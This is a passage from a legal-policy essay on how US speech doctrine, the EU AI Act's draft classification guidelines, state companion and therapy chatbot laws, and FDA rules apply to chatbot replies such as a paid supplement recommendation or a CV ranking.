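
Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, would have upheld the lower courts' approach. Her definition of "professional medical speech" depends on purpose. It covers what a medical professional says to a patient within their professional relationship, on a matter of professional expertise, to provide care. Under it, Chiles could tell a client that she believed in conversion therapy, but she could not provide it if the client was a minor. Jackson also doubted that neutral medical rules exist. She thought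 that a state takes a side when it forbids doctors to encourage suicide or dietitians to tell anorexic patients to eat less, and that it should do so.

Jackson's definition is workable for human professionals because the licence, the appointment and the patient's file help to show when someone is providing care. A general-purpose chatbot has none of these to help a court decide whether the breathing exercise is treatment for insomnia or the sort of thing a friend suggests. Her definition is also not the law, because the majority refused to create a separate category for professional speech.

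The decision makes it risky for a state to rely on the word "therapy" when regulating chatbots. If outputs are protected, or if users have a strong right to receive them, a law that calls a supportive conversation "treatment" will still have to survive First Amendment review. The strictness of that review may depend on how the state writes the law. A rule that nobody may offer therapy without a licence resembles the traditional licensing laws that Gorsuch described, which set qualifications rather than opinions, and is closer to Kagan's open question. But a rule that bars a chatbot from encouraging self-harm while letting it discourage self-harm favours one viewpoint. A state would have strong arguments for such a rule, including that it prevents deaths, but *Chiles* doesn't settle whether they would succeed.

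None of the three opinions discusses AI. *SCOTUS to Colorado*, written for the technology trade association NetChoice, says the decision has implications for free expression online, far beyond counselling. The point about labels probably does extend that far. But Chiles was a person whose right to speak nobody doubted, while existing doctrine had not settled whether a chatbot's reply is speech. NetChoice also says the decision did not change that doctrine.

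### What carries over from human messages and what is new

Hidden payments and mixed content existed before chatbots. Usana allegedly paid for its top rating in a supplement guide, and Chrestensen printed a protest on the back of an advertisement. Courts can approach chatbot cases in much the same way, starting with contracts and internal messages. But other parts of their method rely on facts about human authors that may be missing for AI outputs.

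The speaker is harder to identify when a chatbot recommends a supplement for pay. The supplement maker paid for the mention, the chatbot company trained and instructed the model, and the user asked for the reply. This is less of an obstacle than the scholarly dispute over it suggests. In the Nike case, California's highest court asked whether the speaker sold goods or spoke for a business that did. A chatbot company paid to recommend a supplement speaks for the supplement's maker in that sense, so a court could hold the company responsible for the recommendation it arranged without deciding who "wrote" the sentence.

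Motive is harder to establish, because nobody has one for the individual reply. A copywriter who worked on the supermarket's page congratulating Michael Jordan complained that it was "too selly", but no employee decided to mention the supplement to this user at two in the morning. People at the company did decide to sign the contract and instruct the model, so judges can look for a motive there, but linking it to a particular reply may be impossible. Suppose the model named the supplement in 2 of every 100 replies to sleepless users before the maker paid, and names it in 30 now. The payment evidently accounts for most of the 30, but nobody can tell which ones. A court could sensibly treat every mention as an advertisement while the contract lasts, though this would include a few that the model would have made without the payment.

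A chatbot's message usually has an audience of one, the user, who also strongly influences its purpose. A judge could infer something about Nike's purpose from its choice to write to athletic directors, but a chatbot company doesn't choose what its users ask. If the owner of a health food shop asks for "a few soothing sentences that end by recommending our magnesium", the result may match the sleepless user's reply word for word. The sales purpose is then the shop's, and the text becomes an advertisement when the owner posts it. The request is good evidence of purpose if a court can see it, but users can misstate why they want something.

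A court can read a model's reply as easily as a pamphlet, but Youngs printed the same eight pages for everyone, so one judgment covered every copy. A model may write a different reply each time, mentioning the supplement in the first sentence for one user and in passing for another. Judging one reply does little to settle the next, and there are far too many to judge individually. JURIST put the number of ChatGPT users at 800 million in October 2025. If each received one reply a week and one reply in a thousand contained a doubtful product mention, there would be 800,000 doubtful mentions a week. Even for Jewel's single page, the appeals court's decision came more than four years after the page appeared.

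The separability test carries over best to AI outputs. As in *Fox*, only the company's choice joins the two kinds of speech, since the company can leave out the instruction to mention the supplement. It can also run the same request without that instruction and see what the model writes, whereas a judge had to imagine Chrestensen's handbill without the protest. But it may still be impossible to cut the advertisement out of a finished reply. A sentence such as "Your body is ready to rest, and this supplement can help your mind catch up" both comforts and sells, much as Nike's statements about wages served two purposes at once.

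A company might argue that advertising pays for a free chatbot, as it pays for newspapers and the Yellow Pages. This argument worked for the Yellow Pages in 2012. It is weaker for chatbots because advertising can pay for them without being part of their answers. OpenAI, for example, places labelled ads below its chatbot's answers.

### The sleepless user's reply under *Bolger* and *Fox*

If outputs count as speech and the reply labels the supplement as a paid mention, the recommendation has all three features that Marshall listed in *Bolger*. The label identifies it as an advertisement, it names a product, and the payment provides an economic motive. A court would probably call it commercial speech, so a state would be fairly free to ban misleading claims in it and require factual disclosures.

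The comforting sentences would not change this, just as the budgeting lessons in *Fox* did not give the Tupperware party more protection. The advertisement might reduce the protection of the comfort and the breathing exercise, but that is less certain. Marshall classified *Plain Talk* as a whole, although nearly all of it was health information. If the law applied only to paid claims, a court could avoid that result by judging the recommendation alone. If a state banned all sponsored replies to people in distress, the ban would cover the comfort too, and the company would have a better argument for stricter review.

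Without the payment, the same reply would probably get full protection. It would still name a product, and the company would still hope to keep a paying subscriber. Marshall said that neither fact alone is enough to make speech commercial, and a court would be unlikely to find them enough together, since both are also true of a magazine that reviews products for its subscribers. Under *Fox*, advice for a fee is not commercial speech unless it proposes a sale. A state that objected to an exaggerated claim about the supplement would have a much weaker case than if the recommendation were paid for, although the user could suffer the same harm from believing the claim. New York's attorney general had a similar problem with pregnancy centres that made disputed medical claims but charged nothing.

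The maker may still have influenced the unpaid reply. If the model learned about sleep from web pages full of the maker's marketing, it may repeat the maker's claims even if nobody arranged it. The maker wanted to sell the supplement but had no dealings with the chatbot company, which had no particular wish to promote it. The *Bolger* test depends on one speaker having both the motive and the message, so it offers little help when a model in one company's product repeats another company's sales pitch.

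In the next version, the maker pays but the reply has no label. The economic motive is as strong as in the labelled version, but the company no longer concedes that the recommendation is an advertisement. Marshall wrote in his footnote that a message need not have all three features to be commercial speech, and the Ninth Circuit was willing to treat the supplement guide as commercial speech because of payments that its author had allegedly concealed. A court that knew about the contract would probably treat the unlabelled reply the same way. Hiding the payment would also help the state's case, because a paid recommendation that looks independent is arguably misleading.

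The payment is hard to detect because the user sees the same words as in the unpaid version. Asking the chatbot why it suggested the supplement would not replace questioning a copywriter under oath, because the model may have no information about the contract and its explanation would be another output. An outsider would usually need a lawsuit or an investigation to see the contract and the company's instructions to the model.

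Finally, suppose the user asks, "Which supplement should I buy to help me sleep?" A brand name was a little suspicious in a reply to someone who only said they couldn't sleep, but any useful answer to this question would include one. The second *Bolger* factor is therefore almost no help in deciding whether the company is selling. If nobody paid for the recommendation, it is consumer advice, much like a product review, and would normally have full protection. If the maker paid, it is an advertisement, and the mix of purposes is simpler because the user came to shop, not for comfort.

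A paid recommendation isn't neutral advice, even when the user asked for a recommendation. Someone who asks which product to buy wants a good one, which may not be the one whose maker paid. *Bolger* handles this correctly because its factors concern the speaker's motive, not the reader's. But if the company hides the payment, the user is even less likely to suspect an advertisement than in the original conversation, because they asked for a recommendation.

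## How the EU AI Act assigns a system to a tier by intended purpose

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers to classify whole AI systems before putting them on the market, whereas the US tests classify messages, usually after someone has sent them. A system whose intended purpose includes a use that the Act treats as high-risk is still legal, but it has to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk assessment and human oversight.

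This avoids having to find a motive for one chatbot reply among millions. But it assumes that a provider can say in advance what a system is for, which is much easier for a CV-screening tool than for a general assistant. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines in which it tried to fit general assistants into the scheme. The guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but regulators will probably start from them.

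### The provider's own description

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. That purpose is judged by what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, so intentions that appear in none of these don't count. A definition like this would have excluded the copywriter's complaint in the Michael Jordan case.

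Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that a provider could still expect. Such misuse doesn't make a system high-risk. An assistant's tier can therefore depend on whether ranking job applicants is one of its intended purposes or a misuse, even though the recruiter may do exactly the same thing in either case.

The European Commission explains in the draft that a system is in scope of the Act if its intended purpose includes a listed use, even as one purpose among several, so nobody has to identify the main purpose. The FCC took much the same approach to dual-purpose calls.

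Human review doesn't change the classification, since checking a ranking doesn't change what the ranking is for. It also doesn't matter whether anyone ever uses the system in the listed way. The provider has to judge the intended use before launch, and the system must meet the requirements from then on.

### Two routes to the high-risk tier

Article 6 provides two routes to the high-risk tier. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The AI in a surgical robot is a typical example. The purpose of such a system is rarely in doubt, because the product has a narrow function and an outside body has to examine it.

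The second route is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can add to it under certain conditions. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

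The same function can be on or off the high-risk list depending on whom it serves. Software that compares CVs with a job description is high-risk if recruiters use it to choose applicants. In the Commission's draft examples, software that makes the same comparison to help an applicant improve a CV is not on the list, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees the advice. A general assistant can do both, sometimes for a recruiter and an applicant for the same job.

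Nothing in the reply to the sleepless user appears to be on the Annex III list, which doesn't mention advertising supplements or comforting people. The list includes emotion recognition, but only from biometric data such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, so a chatbot that infers anxiety from the user's words would not be high-risk on that ground. It could be high-risk only because of something else it can do.

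### Exemptions for minor tasks, and the limit for profiling

A provider can exempt a system that has an Annex III purpose if the system does too little to affect anyone much. Under Article 6(3), it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the style of a finished text.
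- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The provider makes this assessment itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database, but national authorities can check the result. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

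Its recruitment examples show that a small change in what a system does can remove the exemption. A system that extracts information from CVs and puts it in a searchable database is exempt, as is one that schedules interviews or confirms that an applicant belongs to the bar. A system that scores or ranks applicants is not exempt, because the recruiter may rely on its judgement. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself is high-risk, because the qualifications affect who can get the job. A recruiter using a general assistant could move from the exempt use to the high-risk one by leaving the qualifications out of the prompt.

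A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Merely grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement. In the Commission's example, a system that checks past hiring decisions for bias is exempt if it works on anonymous data after the decisions are complete, but a similar system that also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics is not. Ranking applicants by suitability almost certainly counts as profiling, so a provider could not exempt a CV-ranking system even by persuading a regulator that the ranking was only preparatory.

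### When somebody else changes the purpose

A provider can't control everything that happens to a system after selling it, so Article 25(1) gives the provider's duties to another party in three situations. The first is when a company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. The second is when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system and it remains high-risk. The third, which matters most for general assistants, is when someone changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

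It is unclear what it means to "modify the intended purpose". Article 3(12) defines that purpose by the provider's intentions and documents, which a customer can't change by typing a request. Under an overly literal reading of that definition, the third situation would never arise. It presumably covers a customer that adopts the system for a new purpose of its own, but the Commission has left the details to separate guidelines on Article 25, which it is still preparing.

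### The draft's treatment of general-purpose systems

Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft explain how to apply these definitions. Providers should describe the uses they intend and state a system's scope unambiguously. If a system is meant for many contexts, they should describe those contexts clearly enough to show whether any of them is high-risk.

Under paragraph 12, the Commission would treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly to high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which Article 3(12) doesn't mention by name.

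A provider can avoid this result by excluding high-risk uses, but excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the product's marketing, examples or positioning promote those uses. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

Under this paragraph of the draft, a use that no document mentions falls within the intended purpose if the provider markets the system broadly, even though documents define that purpose. The paragraph also makes foreseeability relevant to intended purpose, not only to misuse. A foreseeable use is misuse if the provider has properly excluded it, but it is part of the intended purpose if the provider has advertised a tool for everything and excluded nothing.

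In the draft's section on elections, the provider also shows what a system is for partly through how the system behaves. Annex III covers systems intended to influence how people vote, and the Commission says that a system must be directed at such influence and not just "incidentally capable of it". It says that general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards are outside this category, and gives as examples a chatbot that clearly refuses to give voting advice and one that provides only neutral facts about elections and candidates.

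The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a civil society group, welcomed this but thought the rule was too hard to find. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), EPD reads the passage as implying that a chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voting advice tool, and asks the Commission to say so explicitly and explain which safeguards would be sufficient. This is also unclear for hiring, where the draft gives no example of an adequate safeguard. Refusing to compare CVs would presumably be enough, but the chatbot would then also refuse a careers teacher who wanted to compare CVs for a class.

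### Multi-step and agentic systems

Under the draft, several AI systems count as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The exemptions available to the separate systems then don't apply, which prevents a provider from avoiding the high-risk tier by dividing a system into modules that each do something minor.

The clearest example in the Commission's draft comes from the courts. A system helps judges with large numbers of similar cases in three steps:

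1. It extracts the relevant facts from each claim and groups claims with similar facts.
2. It searches earlier decisions for similar cases and patterns of legal reasoning.
3. It suggests an outcome and drafts passages for the judgment.

A system that performed only the first step could be exempt as preparatory, but the three together are high-risk because their combined output may affect the judgment. Similarly, court transcription software is outside the list if it only turns speech into text, but may not be if another system then selects the key arguments from the transcript.

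The same principle applies to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A recruitment agent might read CVs into a database, compare them with the vacancy, invite the best ten applicants and schedule their interviews. The draft exempts reading in CVs and scheduling interviews when a separate system performs them, but the agent as a whole would be high-risk.

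This partly answers the objection in *Mind The Gap*, the 2026 paper that called the Act's intended purpose too "static" for agents that find their own methods. A regulator can consider the whole chain of actions without approving each step in advance. But the chain still needs an intended high-risk purpose. If a company sells an agent for general office work and the agent starts ranking applicants on its own initiative, its classification again depends on how broadly the provider described it.

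The draft isn't consistent about agents. Paragraph 75 includes the condition about a high-risk purpose, but paragraph 90 can be read as denying the exemptions to any system that is part of an agentic system, whatever the agent's purpose. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for business software companies, objects to both paragraphs. According to BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the maker of a harmless component could acquire high-risk duties because a customer it has never dealt with built the component into a hiring tool. Paragraph 75 doesn't clearly have that effect, since it classifies the combined system without specifying who is responsible for it. Paragraph 90 comes closer, because under it the component itself "will still be classified as high-risk". The Commission could fix this by stating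 that the duties belong to whoever assembles the combined system.

### The CV ranking in four versions

A recruiter gives a program two hundred CVs and asks for the best ten, in order. In the first version of this case, the program is a dedicated hiring tool and its provider advertises it as one. The intended purpose is recruitment, so point 4(a) applies. The Commission gives an almost identical example, a matching tool that produces lists such as "top 5 candidates" for recruiters who are free to overrule it. That tool is high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. The employer, as a deployer, has lighter duties than the provider.

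The second version uses a general assistant, which its provider advertises for writing, research and office work without mentioning or excluding hiring. Under Article 3(12) alone, the provider could argue that it never specified recruitment as a use. That argument fails under paragraph 12 of the draft, because the provider has presented the assistant as broadly applicable and anyone could foresee that recruiters would give it CVs. The whole assistant is then high-risk, so the provider also owes high-risk duties if the sleepless user has the same product, even though that conversation has nothing to do with any use in Annex III.

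In the third version, the assistant's terms of service prohibit recruitment, but a video on the provider's website shows a personnel manager using it to shortlist applicants. This is the contradiction that paragraph 12 describes, so the exclusion fails and the assistant is high-risk. The situation is apparently common, since the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly advertise uses in human resources and recruitment. The case would be harder to judge if the website offered the assistant to "every team in your company" without showing a personnel department. The exclusion would probably still fail, because the limit appears in only one document.

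In the fourth version, the provider's terms and instructions both prohibit use in recruitment, and its marketing shows only other uses. An employer uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway. For the provider this is misuse, which doesn't make the assistant high-risk, so the question is whether Article 25 makes the employer a provider.

An employer probably modifies a general assistant's intended purpose if it writes standing instructions for ranking applicants, connects the assistant to its applications database and tells the whole personnel department to use it. The employer has then turned a general tool into a hiring tool. It is much less clear whether one recruiter modifies the purpose by pasting in CVs, since this leaves the assistant unchanged. If this counts, a small firm takes on the duties of an AI provider for a model it did not build and can't inspect. If it doesn't, nobody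 has those duties, even though the assistant ranks applicants just as a dedicated hiring tool would.

BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) argues that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer modifies the system's purpose, so the customer must be responsible. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, asked the Commission to specify when deployers take on providers' responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. BSA's reading would turn many employers into providers without their noticing.

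### Whether the draft still tests purpose

BSA mainly objects that paragraph 12 replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability. It argues that a general-purpose system can by nature serve many uses, and that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk one. It concludes that most general assistants would be high-risk and the distinction between the two categories would disappear. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses. DLA Piper also finds that the paragraph effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, which may be hard to rebut.

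The objection overstates what the draft requires. Outside the passage on elections, paragraph 12 concerns how a provider describes and limits its system and doesn't require technical prevention. A pure capability test would put two assistants with identical capabilities in the same tier, but under the draft they can be in different tiers if one provider excludes hiring throughout its materials and the other doesn't.

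But BSA has a reasonable point about the text of the Act. Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified in the information supplied by the provider", and it is hard to argue that a provider has specified a use it never mentioned. The Commission's best answer is that a company offering help with any office task has specified hiring about as much as it has specified writing letters. That is convincing for a product advertised to businesses for all their work, but weaker for a chatbot whose provider only says that people can ask it questions. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide which uses a general description covers.

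The opposite criticism is that, under the draft, a provider could escape the high-risk tier through careful wording alone. It could add a well-written exclusion to every document and leave its model unchanged, while recruiters kept pasting CVs into the assistant. A regulator could easily check the documents but would learn little from them about how people use the assistant.

The usual reply is that providers control how they present their products. A company that wants to sell to personnel departments can accept the high-risk duties, and one that doesn't want the duties can exclude hiring uses and give up those sales. This seems fair to providers, and it gives the exclusion a cost in lost sales, because a company can't advertise a use that it disowns. A consistent exclusion should also discourage large employers, whose lawyers read contracts and will see that the employer may be taking on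 a provider's duties. It will do much less to stop a recruiter who has never opened the terms of service. So the reply justifies making providers responsible for their own marketing, but it doesn't show that applicants will be protected once that marketing matches the exclusion.

In its consultation response, BSA proposed a standard that is easier to meet than the draft's exclusion: a system should escape the high-risk tier if its provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. A provider could meet that standard and still willingly let recruiters use its assistant, because saying that the assistant wasn't designed for hiring doesn't prohibit using it for hiring. BSA also asked for examples of contractual limits that would be sufficient. That request is fairer, because Annex III contains many separate uses and the draft doesn't show providers how to exclude all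 of them clearly and concretely enough.

Civil society groups have mostly pushed for broader coverage. EPD had earlier criticised the Act for requiring intention, which leaves out many systems that affect elections, and it found the draft broader than expected. According to CADE, CDT Europe thinks several of the draft's exclusions rest on too narrow a reading of Annex III, for instance in educational assessment and welfare administration.

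### The guidelines' status and the dates that apply

The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. EPD wrote in September that the Commission would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, but the Commission had apparently not done so by early December. Paragraph 12 could still change, and providers now reviewing their marketing have only the draft to work from.

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed both dates. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on 29 June that the EU Council had given the law its final approval. The Annex III rules, including those on recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and the Annex I rules from 2 August 2028.

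One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Providers can use such standards to show that they comply without arguing each requirement from first principles. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

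Providers of assistants already on the market may have even longer to comply. The Act exempts operators of high-risk systems released before a cut-off date, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The Commission's draft sets the cut-off at 2 August 2026, and BSA wants it moved to 2 December 2027 to match the new timetable. The choice of date could decide whether the rules apply at all to a hiring tool that rarely changes. If a new model counts as a significant design change, providers of general assistants may not benefit for long, because they often replace the underlying models.

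## US rules for companion, therapy and health chatbots

US states have no equivalent of the EU's list of high-risk uses. Most states that regulate chatbots treat them as a type of product, so each law needs a definition that separates the chatbots that worry legislators from those that, for example, help with spreadsheets. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early that year. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorted such bills into eleven approaches to defining chatbots. Some of the main definitions don't mention purpose, but the exemptions usually do.

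### Capability, behaviour, design and public access

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, uses a capability test. According to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is a companion. A general assistant that remembers its users could easily meet this definition. Three other lawyers, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, call the definition broad, and the title of their article, *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, suggests that it could cover such assistants.

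A tester can check a capability by talking to the chatbot, which is easier than proving what a company intended. But "social needs" is a loose standard, because almost any fluent chatbot could meet some social need of a lonely person.

New York's definition, in New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), depends mainly on behaviour. An AI companion is a system "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things:

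- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

The law covers only systems that do all three, so a company could avoid it by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted questions about feelings. That would still remove one of the features that worried legislators. The word "designed" makes the test less objective than it looks, because a company can say that its assistant remembers users' preferences to save them time rather than to simulate a friendship.

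As introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, the proposed *GUARD Act* (2025) covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. The digital rights group EFF objected that this definition would easily include general tools like ChatGPT. The Future of Privacy Forum classified the bill as based on intent, meaning what a company designs or markets a chatbot to do, although the bill's definition didn't mention marketing.

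The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced that definition with one based on conduct. The amended bill covers any chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction", either by showing persistent affection or engaging with the user's emotional disclosures, or by presenting a lasting persona and holding itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Companies would have to verify the age of every user of such a chatbot and bar anyone under 18, or face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. The committee approved the bill unanimously, according to K-12 Dive. The bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote when ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) appeared in late June, and it had apparently not received one by early December.

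Other states base their definitions on public access. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, found that 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, and that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had the broadest definition. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), which takes effect in July 2027, covers any AI service that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation", whether or not it forms a relationship with the user. This should cover most chatbots that people use at home, though a company could argue that its assistant primarily does research or writes code and that conversation is only how people operate it.

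### "Only", "solely" and "primarily"

Definitions this broad would also cover an airline's customer service bot, so legislators wrote exemptions, most of which depend on what a system is for. California's exemptions include bots "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity or technical assistance. New York exempts systems that businesses use "solely" for customer service, but efficiency tools need only be "primarily designed and marketed" for that use. Some of Idaho's nine exemptions use the word "only" and others use "primarily".

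An airline's bot might reassure a stranded passenger who says she is frightened of flying before it rebooks her flight. If "only" is read strictly, one such conversation could end the bot's exemption, much as one marketing purpose turns a customer service call into an advertisement under the FCC's approach. If the standard is "primarily", the bot can comfort passengers often and stay exempt, as long as most of its work is rebooking. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many bills don't specify whether a system's primary purpose is enough to exempt it.

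"Used" is also ambiguous because a bot's operator and its users may use it for different things. An accounting firm could set up an assistant for productivity and never learn that one of its clients talks to it about his divorce. A court that went by the firm's use would exempt the assistant, but one that went by the client's might not.

Idaho also exempts a chatbot that is a feature of other software, if that software isn't itself a conversational service. An assistant inside a word processor could therefore be exempt while the same model on its own website was covered, even if both gave a worried user the same reply. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to write the states' rules to exempt some of their key products.

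A later New York law exempts some game characters based on how they behave. New York State Senate's *Section 1539* (2026), part of a law on online platforms that takes effect in January 2027, reuses the state's definition of a companion but excludes game characters that stay strictly within the fiction and don't start or continue conversations about the player's real life or feelings. A regulator could check this by playing the game, without asking why the developer made the character.

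Under most of these laws, a company loses fairly little if its chatbot is wrongly classified. Eichen and Leong describe a common structure in which operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI, respond properly to talk of self-harm, and give minors extra protection. A general assistant can do all this without becoming less useful. Classification matters much more when it can trigger a ban, as it would for minors under the GUARD Act and already does for everyone under Illinois's therapy law.

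### Illinois's ban on therapy without a licensed professional

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law in August 2025. It forbids anyone to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health.

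"Improve" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. Diagnosis and treatment are recognisable activities, but a running club also improves people's mental health, and some members join for that reason. Read literally, the definition could include a meditation app, a mood diary or a chatbot that cheers people up. "Provided to" limits it to services offered for that purpose, but the Act doesn't specify whose statements or conduct show the purpose.

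The Act has three exemptions. The first two are of little use to a chatbot company because they cover religious counselling by clergy or other religious leaders and peer support by people with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction. The third covers self-help materials and educational resources for the public, as long as they "do not purport to offer therapy". A library of recorded breathing exercises fits this exemption well. If a chatbot composes a new exercise for each user, the exercises are harder to describe as "materials", and nothing in the Act settles whether they qualify.

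Licensed therapists can use AI for administrative work and record-keeping, but they may not let it conduct "therapeutic communication" with clients. That term includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, but only in a clinical or professional setting. This limit suggests that legislators weren't trying to ban every sympathetic chatbot. It also means that a client in Chicago can get reassurance from a general assistant between appointments, even though their therapist can't let an AI system provide the same reassurance.

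The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't define a violation. A popular app could owe millions if each conversation counts as one, but at most $10,000 if each product does, which is a small sum for a large company.

Enforcement starts with complaints, which the department investigates as it would any report of unlicensed practice. Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots* reports that Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department, declined to discuss examples of what was illegal and said he would follow "the letter of the law". Complaints are likely to lead investigators to apps that advertise themselves as therapists, because anyone who dislikes such an app can send the department a screenshot. A user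 who feels better after talking to a general assistant has no reason to report it.

### Why Ash left Illinois and ChatGPT did not

Ash is a chatbot that its makers marketed as "the first AI designed for therapy". Soon after the Act passed, it began blocking users in Illinois. Its message, quoted in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (Rinehart, 2025), explained that the state was still working out its policy on such services and that "we've decided not to operate in Illinois" in the meantime. Ash's makers would have struggled to argue that it didn't offer therapy, because they had advertised it for that purpose.

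ChatGPT remained available. Its maker doesn't sell it as therapy, but many people use it that way, and Rinehart calls this a regulatory blind spot. The department could argue that a company provides a service to improve mental health if it knows many people use its product for that purpose and trains the product to respond well. But this argument has no obvious limit, since it would also apply to a search engine that puts helpline numbers at the top of its results.

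The law has therefore had its clearest effect on a company that was open about its purpose. Some Illinois users may have moved from Ash to general assistants not built for therapy, although there is no good evidence of how many. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the *Daily Herald* that she saw no way to stop people from using chatbots for emotional support. The ban can still protect people who would have trusted a product because it was marketed as therapy. The regulator's announcement of the law (IDFPR, 2025) cited a report that a therapy chatbot had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict.

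No penalty under the Illinois Act, or court challenge to it, appears to have become public by early December 2026. A company challenging the Act could now cite *Chiles v. Salazar*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a counsellor's speech as conduct just because the state called it treatment. Other states have adopted bans anyway. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. Utah's milder 2025 law permits mental health chatbots but requires disclosures, restricts advertising and protects users' privacy.

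States have brought public cases under other laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over characters that claimed to be licensed professionals. White (2026) then tested chatbots on five other sites for *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, and every one produced a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. A false licence claim is much easier to prove than a therapeutic purpose, because an official can look up the number. In October, 40 attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's developer to ask for protections in any sale of the business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists and therapists, but bases the states' concerns on consumer protection and privacy.

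### The FDA's test of intended use

Federal law regulates some health chatbots under a much older rule for medical devices. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for objective evidence of that intention, mainly in the seller's claims on labels, in advertisements and on its website. This test is similar to intended purpose in EU law, but the FDA's regulations also let it consider a product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

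In 2016, Congress excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from device regulation if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. Under its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, the FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against low-risk products sold with only wellness claims. These claims can cover relaxation, stress and sleep habits, but not treating an anxiety disorder. Sellers may mention some chronic conditions, but only to claim that a healthy lifestyle may reduce the risk of these conditions or help people live well with them. An app that teaches slow breathing can therefore avoid device regulation if its seller promises that it will help people unwind before bed, but may become a device if the seller promises that it will cure their insomnia.

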